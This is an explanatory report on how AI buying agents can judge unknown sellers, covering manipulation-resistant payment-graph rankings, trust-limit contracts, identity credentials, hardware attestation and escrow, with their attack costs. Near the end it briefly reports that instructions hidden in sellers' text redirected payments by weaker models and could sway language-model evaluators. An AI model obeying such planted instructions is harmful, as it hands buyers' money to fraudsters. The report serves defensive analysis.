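Anduin starts with a graph that has buyers on one side and sellers on the other. An address that both buys and sells appears once on each side. A link joins each buyer to each seller it paid in the last 90 days, and the width of the link is usually the total the buyer paid that seller.

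To find a forecast for the delivery agent, Anduin looks for routes with exactly three links:

1. from the agent to a seller it has paid, such as the map company
2. from the map company to another of its customers
3. from that customer to a seller the agent has never paid, such as a weather service

A seller that no such route reaches gets no score. Anduin ranks the others by how much could flow to them from the agent.

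A simpler way to use the same routes is collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought", which counts how many of the map company's customers have paid the weather service. An attacker can raise that count with a fake customer that makes one tiny payment to the map company and another to the attacker's own weather service. A rule that adds up what those customers spent at the weather service is even weaker. The attacker needs only one fake customer, which pays the map company a tiny amount and then sends a huge payment to the attacker's own shop. In the researchers' test, beating that rule cost about two cents.

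### Three ways to measure the flow

Ramji and colleagues propose three rules and compare them on a small example. Suppose the delivery agent has paid the map company $4. A courier has paid the map company and the weather service $8 each, and a florist has paid them $1 each.

| Rule | Calculation | Score of the weather service |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | Everything has to pass through the agent's $4 link | 4 |
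| Sum | The courier and the florist each get their own $4 allowance: min(4, 8, 8) + min(4, 1, 1) | 5 |
| Amplified flow | The two allowances form one $8 link that both can use: min(8, 8 + 1) | 8 |

Under plain flow, no stranger can score more than the agent has spent with sellers it knows, but many strangers reach that limit and tie. The sum rule gives more weight to a seller that several customers have chosen. The florist uses only $1 of its $4 allowance, and amplified flow lets the courier use the rest.

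When the agent and another customer have several sellers in common, the sum rule measures their connection by taking the smaller of their two payments to each shared seller and adding these up. If the agent paid $4 for maps and $3 for traffic data, and the courier paid the same sellers $8 and $2, their connection is min(4, 8) + min(3, 2) = $6. The courier then adds $6 to the weather service's score, or the amount it paid the weather service if that is less.

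### Why more accounts don't raise the score

Suppose an attacker sets up a weather service and a thousand fake customers. Ramji and colleagues assume that the attacker controls none of the sellers the agent already knows, and that no honest customer has paid the service. Every route to the service must then pass from an honest seller to one of the fake customers.

The width of that link is the amount the fake customer has paid the honest seller. If the fake customers have paid *m* dollars in total to sellers the agent knows, the links between them have a combined width of *m*. Everything that reaches the attacker's weather service has to cross those links, so its score can't exceed *m*. Opening more accounts doesn't raise this limit. If the attacker divides $100 among a thousand fake customers, each gets a link 10 cents wide, and the total is still $100.

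The same argument applies to amplified flow, which raises the capacity of only the links between the agent and the sellers it knows. The flow must still pass through the links to the fake customers. Under the sum rule, each fake customer adds at most what it has paid those sellers, so the total is again at most *m*.

An attacker that spreads its money well reaches this limit, gaining a full dollar of score for each dollar it spends. It also doesn't have to pay separately for every victim, because a dollar spent at a popular map company can raise the attacker's score with all of that company's customers.

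### A test on 813 buyers

To test whether the scores are useful, Ramji and colleagues built the graph from payments made up to 21 June 2026 and checked whom buyers paid next. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers made another payment in the following 30 days. The test uses the 813 of them whose first new seller had at least two earlier customers. Their lists had 381 candidates on average, so a random ranking would put the right one first about 0.3% of the time.

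The researchers then added a hostile seller and calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to move that seller up all 813 lists at once. These buyers had spent $41,331 in total during the 90 days.

| Rule | Next seller ranked first | Cost of first place, all buyers | Cost of a top-25 place, all buyers | Cost of first place, largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 | Same ranking for everyone |
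| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 | $1.86 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 | $289 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 | $289 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 | $291 |

Amplified flow predicts about as well as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. On another measure, collaborative filtering does slightly better, ranking the seller a buyer chose above a random alternative 88.0% of the time, compared with 86.9% for amplified flow. Since Anduin doesn't give buyers better recommendations, they would use it for its resistance to forgery.

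Ranking first on every buyer's list costs 20% of what these buyers spent in three months. That should discourage someone who sells worthless one-cent forecasts, but an attacker who targets a single buyer can pay much less. Ranking first on the largest buyer's list costs $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer spent. One fraudulent $500 order would more than cover it.

A place in the top 25 on every list costs $554, or 68 cents per buyer. Such a place matters if the agent reads through a list and chooses by description or price, as it does with the 20 results from Coinbase's catalogue. Faking a top-25 place costs only 11 times as much under amplified flow as under collaborative filtering.

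The real costs could also be lower because the test adds an assumed network fee of 1.7 cents to every payment, both when it measures the width of a link and when it calculates the attacker's spending. Ling and colleagues estimated the fee on Base at about a tenth of a cent, and the facilitator often pays it. A fake customer that buys a one-cent map there would widen its link by 2.7 cents at a cost of about 1.1 cents. Ramji and colleagues report that the exact fee hardly affects their results, but an attacker gains whenever it pays less than the rule assumes. Leaving fees out of the width would solve this, and amplified flow would still rank the next seller first for 22.5% of buyers.

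### Cheaper ways in

Both assumptions in the proof can fail. Suppose the agent once spent $1 with a seller that turns out to belong to the attacker. The attacker can now create a thousand fake customers and have each pay $1 to that seller and $1 to a new weather service that the attacker also owns. Because the attacker receives every payment, it can reuse the same few dollars. On Base, the 2,000 payments would cost about $2 in fees.

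Plain flow would still limit the new weather service's score to $1, because everything has to pass through the agent's $1 link. The sum rule and amplified flow would give it a score of $1,000, because they widen that link for each fake customer. These two rules predict well, but they fail badly if a buyer has ever paid the wrong seller.

An attacker could do this by running two businesses. One sells something cheap and useful, such as postcode lookups, until many agents have used it. The other receives the score and cheats its customers.

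A single business can also exploit the assumption that no honest customer has paid the attacker. Ramji and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that such payments reflect genuine service rather than manipulation. That is true when customers make them, but the score belongs to an address, so a seller can make money while building its reputation, then use the same address to sell something worthless for a much higher price. If honest customers make 1,000 lookups at a tenth of a cent each, the seller earns $1. With the assumed fee included, those payments could add as much as $18 to its score with other buyers.

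Even when both assumptions hold, *m* measures what the attacker spends rather than what it loses. A fake customer that pays for maps receives them, so if the attacker needs the maps for another business or can resell them, faking the score may cost it very little.

### Custom, quality and newcomers

The test measures whether a buyer went on to pay a seller, not whether the purchase was any good. Anduin counts a payment from a cheated customer the same as one from a satisfied customer. Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction, but in 51.1% of the buyer–seller pairs in the data, the buyer paid only once.

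Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the number of different days on which a buyer paid a seller. This version of amplified flow ranked the next seller first for 25.5% of buyers, the best result in the study. It also forces an attacker to wait, since the fake payments have to be made on different days. They left it out of their main comparison because they couldn't put a price on the waiting.

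A buyer that has never paid anyone gets no ranking. Ramji and colleagues suggest giving these buyers a vetted list of sellers, such as Coinbase's catalogue. But Coinbase automatically lists sellers that receive a payment through its service, so new buyers would start with the figures that are easiest to fake. Similarly, a new seller has no score until somebody who shares a seller with the agent buys from it. Even among the 813 buyers, 9.3% chose a next seller that wasn't on their list.

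The 813 buyers are 0.6% of those in the graph, and some may not be independent customers. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an address to itself but don't report removing groups of wallets run by one operator. Ling and colleagues attributed most x402 payments on Base to such groups, which could make any of these rules look more accurate. If twenty wallets follow the same program and one pays a new seller, the ranking will easily predict that the other nineteen will pay it too.

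Circle issues USDC, the stablecoin that most x402 payments use, so it benefits if people value these payment records. Anyone can check the proof, but it would be useful for researchers outside Circle to repeat the test after removing connected wallets.

### Limiting the loss

If a buyer can limit how much dishonest strangers take, it doesn't need to know which strangers are honest. A limit per stranger isn't enough, since one attacker can pose as a hundred strangers. A limit on total spending with strangers would work, although honest newcomers would have to compete with the fake ones for the same money.

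*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proves that a limit of this general kind is possible in an abstract setting. Under its protocol, the worst-case cost per user doesn't depend on the number of users and grows more slowly than the number of interactions.

AgentValve, published in October 2026, applies the method of Post and colleagues to payments between AI agents. A smart contract replaces the site's operator. Each link in the network shows how much trust one agent extends to another, and the contract allows a payment only if routes from buyer to seller have enough unused trust to cover it. Searching the whole network on a blockchain would be expensive, so the buyer finds the routes with ordinary software and the contract checks them. The contract then transfers the money and reserves the trust in a single step, so two payments can't rely on the same trust at the same time.

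The buyer's feedback then releases or destroys the reserved trust and can add a direct link to the seller, much as on the eBay-style site.

Suppose honest agents have only two links to an attacker, each worth $10. The attacker can open 10,000 accounts and give them links worth $1,000 to one another, but the system's main guarantee is that honest agents can't have more than $20 at risk with all these accounts combined at any one time.

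The guarantee doesn't limit losses over time. If the attacker takes $20 and the victims miss the deadline to complain, the trust becomes available again and the attacker can take another $20. *AgentValve* acknowledges this and suggests different deadlines for different services. A cheated buyer also has the same reason to stay silent as on the eBay-style site, because complaining would reduce the trust on its own links. A seller that does $100 of honest work can earn $100 of new trust, which it could later abuse.

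Malicious buyers can also sabotage the network. An attacker that pays an honest seller $10 and reports that it is satisfied gets a $10 link into the honest part of the network. It can then make a payment along a long route through honest agents and complain, which destroys $10 of trust on every link it used. AgentValve limits the damage by setting a maximum route length. If routes can have at most six links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most $5 of trust between them. The attacker may not lose that dollar, because it may get something useful or a refund in return. An attacker can also reserve trust, let the deadline pass and reserve it again, which keeps honest buyers from using it.

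### How many honest payments get through

The researchers tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake accounts, and the amount at risk never rose. Two simple policies that counted positive ratings or their value allowed 10,000 times as much. This confirms that the software follows the rule, but it is little evidence of how attackers would behave in a real market. Measuring how many honest payments the system blocks would be a more informative test.

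For this, they built a graph of 1,055 participants from real transfers on Ethereum between January and August 2026, and larger artificial graphs to represent a mature market. They then tried 100 payments between random pairs. On the Ethereum graph, the payments were worth at most about $12.

| Longest route | Routes per payment | Allowed on the Ethereum graph | Allowed on an artificial graph of 8,192 |
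|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13% | 0% |
| 6 links | Up to 4 | 41% | 85% |
| 10 links | Up to 8 | 50% | 100% |

On the Ethereum graph, 44% of the payments would have failed whatever the limits on routes, because the network didn't contain enough trust for them. Participants there had about 1.5 outgoing links on average, compared with six in the artificial graphs. The artificial graphs also spread links evenly, so their results are probably too optimistic for a real market in which a few sellers have most of the customers.

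Most real payments would be more likely to succeed than these random ones, because 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data were between parties that had already dealt with each other and could use a direct link. But an agent needs the least protection with sellers it already knows, and the system may well refuse a payment to a seller that is new to it.

A payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees on Ethereum, depending on the price of computation there. At the same prices, a payment over a single route with eight links would cost $0.11 to $0.56, and reporting satisfaction adds another $0.01 to $0.07. The typical x402 payment is $0.01, so even the lowest payment fee is four times the purchase price. Fees would be lower on a blockchain such as Base. For larger orders, where an agent has more to lose, the fees on either network are small relative to the purchase.

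### What newcomers pay

Like EigenTrust, AgentValve needs some participants that everyone trusts from the start. It calls them TrustRoots and assumes they are honest. A new seller can buy a link from a TrustRoot for a nonrefundable fee equal to the link's width. The seller has to pay $10 to accept orders of up to $10 from strangers.

This prevents an attacker from getting trust for free by opening more accounts. If the attacker pays $10 for a link, steals $10 and the victim complains, the attacker has gained nothing. But if the victim doesn't complain in time, whatever the attacker steals next is profit.

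Honest sellers pay the same fee, so a forecast seller that earns $0.40 per sale needs 25 sales to recover $10. It pays only once, because the trust becomes available again after each satisfied customer and grows as customers add links of their own. But a deposit would also protect buyers against a $10 theft, and an honest seller would eventually get it back.

New buyers can make their first purchase through a TrustRoot without paying an entry fee, but only from a seller that has a direct link from that TrustRoot with enough unused trust. The TrustRoots also have a limited budget for new links, so whoever sets it decides how quickly strangers can enter the market.

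## What do identity checks and checks on the work prove?

Ratings, deposits and payment records help a buyer guess how a stranger will behave. A buyer can also check the seller's identity or the work itself. People often call a seller "verified" after any of these checks, although they prove different things. The table shows what the delivery agent could learn from each check when it buys a forecast.

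| Question | How the weather service passes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the same key as before? | It signs a message with the key it used last month | Someone may have bought or stolen the key |
| Who is legally behind it? | It shows a credential that names a registered company | The company may be an empty shell, or bad at forecasting |
| Did the stated program run? | A chip in its server signs a statement that the program ran | The program may have read yesterday's data |
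| Was the result good? | The next day's weather matches the forecast | The next forecast may be worse |

The checks on a seller's key, owner and program don't establish the quality of its forecast, which could be worthless even if the seller passes all three, or excellent even if the seller is an anonymous newcomer that passes none.

### Proving control of a key

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that its owner derives from a pair of cryptographic keys instead of getting it from a company. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a linked document. To check the identifier, a buyer picks a new message, the seller signs it with the private key, and the buyer tests the signature against the public key. Because the message is new each time, an impostor can't pass the check by copying an old signature.

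*Who is the 'I' in AI?* works through an impersonation attempt that fails. AgentX is a trading program with a good reputation, and a rival program, AgentY, tries to pass as AgentX to one of its trading partners. If AgentY presents AgentX's identifier, it can't sign the partner's message because it doesn't have AgentX's private key. If it presents its own identifier, the signature is valid, but the partner looks up the identifier and finds that it belongs to AgentY.

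This works only if the partner already knows which identifier belongs to the AgentX it trusts and nobody has stolen the key. Many agents lack even this protection. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders in which 46% still identified agents by shared API keys, secret strings that work for anyone who copies them.

The paper's theorem on "Sybil and impersonation resistance" covers only impersonation. An attacker can still create any number of new identifiers, each with a valid key. The paper's defense against this is the network fee for each registration, which is meant to make mass registration too expensive. But Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 ERC-8004 registrations, most of them placeholders, which suggests that the fee is too low to do so.

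Honest companies can fail a key check too. A developer on Ethereum's forum described businesses that have a custodian sign their payments. The proofs of payment attached to ratings point to the custodian's key, so when a business changes custodian, part of its history stays tied to the old custodian's key.

### Who answers for the agent

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* connects a key to a person using verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that one party makes about another and that outsiders can check. In the paper's example, Alice signs one credential that names her as AgentX's owner and another that lets it make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. She can withdraw this permission early, and trades above $10,000 wait 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, so that a withdrawal has time to take effect. AgentX submits a $50,000 trade, and Alice withdraws permission five blocks later. Her withdrawal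 becomes final after another 20 blocks, and the trade fails.

But "Alice" may be identified only by another key. According to the paper, if an owner uses a pseudonym, the system can show who is responsible but can't make them pay for damage beyond the money they locked up in advance.

Someone therefore has to check documents. Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials, wants to bind each agent to a credential from a government or a bank, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. On 8 September 2026, five US regulators, including the financial crime agency FinCEN, allowed banks to accept verifiable credentials when they check their customers. Common rules for agents are less advanced. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the American standards agency NIST received about 650 responses to a paper on the subject and was still looking for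 baseline requirements in November.

A legal identity makes it more expensive to start again under a new name. Suppose a seller must spend $100 to form a company and get a credential for it. The dishonest forecast seller saves $0.60 on each worthless forecast, so it recovers the $100 after 167 sales. The check would deter a seller that expects to cheat ten customers, but not one that can cheat a thousand before anyone reacts. Customers could also sue, but a one-dollar loss is too small to justify a lawsuit.

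Web domains offer a cheaper kind of identity. Agent Name Service is an open standard that ties an agent's name to a domain, using the same kind of certificates as ordinary websites. It records registrations in a public log. The standard joined the Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects, on 10 November 2026 with the support of 11 organisations, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the specifications as drafts.

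A domain check proves that a seller controls the domain it uses, which may not be the domain the buyer wanted. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that the AI search engine Perplexity sent shoppers looking for the clothing brand Stussy to us-stussy.com and called it the official site. The real site is stussy.com. Both sites' owners could pass a domain check, because each controls the domain it uses.

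### Card schemes mostly check the buyer

The large payment companies have worked mainly on identifying the buying agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a cryptographic signature to an agent's web requests so that shops can recognise the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay ties payment details to one agent and to what its owner has agreed to. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol uses signed instructions that cap an agent's spending. Hasmord's *Check IDs Before Checking Out* (2026), a vendor's blog post, describes a "Know Your Agent" framework from Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant. This framework also concerns who sent the agent and how much it may spend.

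Online sellers need to check agents' identities. The security company DataDome found that roughly 80% of the sites it tested let in agents with false identities. United Airlines said in November that it would block unauthorised agents, after some had made unintended purchases and changed customers' accounts. Delta lets agents book through a customer's account but holds the customer responsible.

The agent can't tell from any of this whether the shop is real. Vorniceanu (2026) reports that Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, which advises payment companies, argues for verifying sellers. The British scam-detection service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular bags from the retailer Russell and Bromley, and several sources in the answer were fraudulent copies of the shop. The real company had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had a site to compare them with. Shoppers who followed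 the links lost money.

Jones argues that a human shopper may notice an odd web address or an unfamiliar brand, and that this defence is lost when an agent shops alone. A fraudster then needs only one page that convinces the agent. Marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay have spent heavily for two decades on checking sellers' identities and monitoring their behaviour afterwards, and Jones thinks this is why buyers trust these marketplaces.

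The claim about agents' judgement is too strong, because the agents that Wu and colleagues tested could recognise nearly all scam sites when asked to judge them. But they often paid scam sites when nobody asked, so a check that doesn't depend on their suspicion would still help. CBS News also cites a test by Podqi, a firm that looks for counterfeit sellers, in which more than 18% of AI tools' answers about where to buy a brand drew on a fake, infringing or invalid site. Podqi's business depends on this problem, and its figure covers more than fraud.

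Visa comes closest to checking both sides. Its Agentic Directory lists merchants that Visa has verified, and agents that use Visa's infrastructure buy only from merchants on the list. Sellers on Shopify or Etsy have also passed those platforms' checks. Jones wants the banks that process card payments to keep reviewing merchants' websites after signing the merchants up, and AI companies to confirm who a merchant is before recommending it.

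These steps would stop most copies of well-known shops. They would help the delivery agent less, because it needs to know whether an obscure weather service is any good, and it may find that service in a catalogue that adds sellers automatically after their first payment.

### Did the stated program run?

A seller can register a fingerprint of its AI model, a short code that changes if the model changes. The fingerprint records which model the seller promised, but another model may answer the customer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes to catch such swaps by monitoring behaviour. In its example, AgentX usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if the response time shifts by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 sets it off. But a replacement that takes 230 milliseconds would pass, and a slow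 network could cause a false alarm.

The most direct test is for a validator to run the same program on the same inputs and compare the results. This at least doubles the computing required. It works less well for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Even small differences between chips can change their answers, so a mismatch isn't proof of cheating unless both sides fix these conditions beforehand. The validator also has to see the inputs, which is a problem if they are medical records or trading plans.

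Validators can save money by repeating only work that someone disputes. AgentChain's developer explained the method on Ethereum's forum. The system holds the buyer's payment and a deposit from the seller. After the seller delivers, anyone has 24 hours to object. Suppose someone disputes a job that took 4 billion computing steps. The seller and the objector split the job into eight parts, find the first part on which they disagree, and split that part into eight again. After 11 rounds they reach a single step, since 8 to the power 11 is about 8.6 billion. A proof then settles who got that step right, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

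An honest seller pays little for this but has to wait a day or more for its money. The system also assumes that somebody will repeat the job to decide whether to object, but few people would bother for a one-cent forecast.

Another participant on Ethereum's forum suggested checking a random sample of jobs. If a validator repeats 5% of a seller's jobs, a seller that cheats every time has a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 jobs undetected (0.95 to the power 60). But a seller that cheats only once, on its largest order, has a 95% chance of going undetected.

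Hardware attestation lets a buyer check which program a seller is running without repeating the work. Some processors have a protected area whose memory even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The buyer compares this fingerprint with that of the advertised program. This adds little computing but requires suitable chips, and the buyer has to trust the company that made them. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted signing keys from such chips, and a dishonest seller might do the same with its own servers. The seller can reduce this risk by renting the machine from an independent cloud provider.

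The signed statement may also cover less than a buyer assumes. For example, a small attested program could pass each question to a cheap model running elsewhere. TRACE, an open standard the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026, addresses part of this problem by recording which software, policies and tools an agent used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. Its software had almost 135,000 downloads within ten weeks, but automated systems account for many such downloads, so the count is a poor measure of how many agents use it.

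A seller can send a cryptographic proof with the answer, showing that a particular program produced it from particular inputs. This requires neither a trusted chip nor running the job again. Checking the proof is quick, and the seller can keep the model secret. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original job, a serious obstacle for large AI models. A security researcher on Ethereum's forum proposed combining such proofs with encrypted computation, so that a validator could check confidential work without seeing the data or trusting any hardware.

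All of these methods test the calculation, not the data that goes into it. If the weather service feeds its program yesterday's measurements, a second run will still match the first, the chip will still sign the result, and the proof will still be valid.

### The missing validation registry

ERC-8004's validation registry would give agents one place to find the results of such checks, but it does not appear to have gone live on the main networks since May 2026. In April it ran only on test networks while its developers decided how to handle hardware attestation, according to QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026). In June the standard's official list gained a new blockchain run by 0G Labs, with only the identity and reputation registries (0G Labs, 2026). Singh reported in September that the developers had withdrawn the validation registry to rework it.

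Some companies have built their own versions. Nillion (2026) launched a validation service on its own network in February, and AgentChain's developer connected its dispute system to a test version of Base.

Ethereum's published standard leaves buyers with a lot to check. The agent's owner names the validator, so a dishonest owner can choose one that approves everybody. A validator can also respond several times to the same request. This lets it replace a provisional result with a final one, but it also means a score can change after a buyer has read it.

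A score may also belong to the wrong job. A participant on Ethereum's forum noticed that the first draft identified work only by a fingerprint of the finished data, so buyer and seller could not refer to a job until that data existed. A seller could get a good score for an easy task and use it to collect payment for a hard one. The participant suggested numbering each job in advance.

### Holding the payment until someone approves the work

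Linking the check to the payment would protect the buyer more than a public score does. ERC-8183, another Ethereum standard, does this with escrow. The buyer pays into a smart contract, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the contract pays the provider or refunds the buyer. If the evaluator hasn't decided by a deadline, the buyer can take the money back. The contract stores a fingerprint of the work, and the work itself is stored elsewhere.

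An evaluator could use any of the methods above. The forum participant who worried about easy tasks said the release of money could depend on a vote, a second run by someone both sides trust, or a hardware attestation. A contract could also pay automatically after a set time unless the client objects.

Escrow protects the buyer only as well as the evaluator does its job. *The Rise of the Agent Economy, Part 2*, by the security company CertiK, examines early code for these contracts. One evaluator contract, for jobs that collect data from websites, accepted a link to the work from whoever asked for the evaluation, without checking that the linked file matched the fingerprint already on the blockchain. The evaluator could therefore judge a file the provider had never submitted, and reject good work or approve bad work. Developers can fix this by comparing the file's fingerprint with the one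 on the blockchain before the evaluation starts. CertiK doesn't report whether they have, so anyone who relies on such a contract would need to check the version in use.

Several of CertiK's other findings describe ways honest parties could lose out. Just after the deadline, the evaluator can still approve payment and the client can already claim a refund, so whichever transaction reaches the blockchain first takes effect. The contracts also allow optional add-ons, such as identity checks, that run after the evaluator's decision. A faulty add-on can cancel a payment the provider has earned but can't block the client's refund after the deadline, so this design favours buyers.

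Evaluators that use language models have a further weakness, because the work they read can contain instructions hidden by the seller. In Microsoft's simulated market, such instructions in sellers' text redirected payments from the weaker models, and they could also manipulate an evaluator that uses a weak model.

For a one-cent forecast, escrow costs more than the purchase. Creating the job, funding it, submitting the work and approving it takes about four transactions. If each costs as much as a rating on Base, about a quarter of a cent, the network fees come to 1.1 cents. The evaluator's fee is extra. Evaluations have no standard price, but one developer on Ethereum's forum considered charging 5 to 20 cents for an automated report on the health of a software project. At 5 cents, an evaluation would cost five times as much as the forecast. Evaluating one forecast in a hundred would reduce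 the average cost to a twentieth of a cent per forecast, or 5% of the price, but would have the same weakness against sellers that cheat rarely.

### How much checking is worth paying for

A check is worth its price if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

cost of the check < chance of cheating × share of cheats it catches × loss

If 5% of unknown sellers cheat and a check catches 80% of the cheaters, the check is worth up to 4% of the possible loss.

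| What the buyer could lose | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|
| $0.01 (the price of a small forecast) | $0.0004 |
| $1 | $0.04 |
| $500 (a large order) | $20 |
| $2,000 (goods that spoil because a forecast was wrong) | $80 |

The last row matters because the loss can be much larger than the price. An agent that sends a truck of fresh food into a storm loses far more than the cent it paid for the forecast. Proof that the forecasting program ran wouldn't help much. For another cent, the agent could buy a second forecast from an unrelated seller and see whether the two agree. That tests the forecast directly, unless both sellers resell the same data.

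Ethereum's standard also recommends matching security to the value at risk, with examples ranging from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds for trusting an agent: its own claims, credentials, proofs (including hardware attestation), deposits, reputation, and limits on what it can do. It concludes that none is enough alone. For actions with serious consequences, it recommends proofs and deposits, supported by credentials and reputation, partly because language models are easy to mislead with claims and ratings. This advice suits calculations. For a forecast or a piece of research, a proof can leave the buyer's main question unanswered, and a deposit only works if someone decides whether the work was good.

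The choice of check also depends on who can carry it out. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can apply fewer controls as its agents deal with more outsiders. Organisations that share a marketplace can still agree on rules, such as whose credentials to accept and who settles disputes. In an open environment, a buyer depends more on public infrastructure, such as the validation registry, which doesn't yet exist.

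The buyer still controls its own spending. A developer of payment software wrote on Ethereum's forum that knowing who a seller is doesn't settle whether an agent may pay it. The developer's system leaves that decision to a separate program that the agent can't bypass. The program enforces spending limits and a list of approved recipients.

### Privacy, exclusion and gatekeepers

Identity checks can reveal a lot about buyers. If an agent shows the same key everywhere, websites can piece together where its owner travels and shops. Checking agents against a central list lets the company that runs the list see every booking. The company can also charge for each check, and the agents stop working if its system fails.

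Indicio proposes a credential that proves one fact without revealing the rest. A buyer's agent could show that it is authorized to spend enough for a purchase without revealing its spending limit. Such a credential doesn't prevent tracking by itself. In the system from *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, an agent chooses which details to disclose but always shows its identifier, so two shops can match their records. The agent could use a different identifier in each shop, but it would then have a separate reputation in each.

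Sellers have a weaker claim to anonymity, since most businesses already publish their names and buyers need an identity to link a seller's track record to. But checks on sellers' programs can expose trade secrets. Competitors might work out a trading agent's strategy from its published response times and decisions. The paper suggests using cryptographic proofs to show that an agent meets a standard without publishing this data.

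Checks can also shut out honest sellers that are small or poor. Early code for ERC-8004 charged 0.005 ether to register an agent, which at $3,000 per ether is $15, or the revenue from 1,500 one-cent sales. A forum participant objected that the same fee could be trivial for one use and prohibitive for another, and the developers agreed to drop it. Requiring credentials could also exclude hobbyists without a company and people in countries whose documents foreign issuers don't accept. Indicio, which sells credentials, argues that automated checks would cost less than today's and make small and cross-border sales worthwhile. That is plausible for sellers who can get a credential, but it doesn't help those who can't. Buyers could still include those sellers by placing only small orders with them.

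Verifying sellers also gives power to whoever does it. A shop that Visa leaves out of its directory can't sell to agents that use Visa's infrastructure, however good its products are. Open registries don't remove this problem. CryptoSlate points out that whoever runs the best search index and filters for ERC-8004's ratings could become a new gatekeeper.

Supporters of open standards reply that anyone can issue credentials under them, and that a neutral body such as the Linux Foundation can keep one company from controlling the rules. Buyers could then choose whose credentials to accept. But most owners will probably keep the list that came with their agent, so a seller that isn't on it will gain little from being able to get a credential elsewhere.
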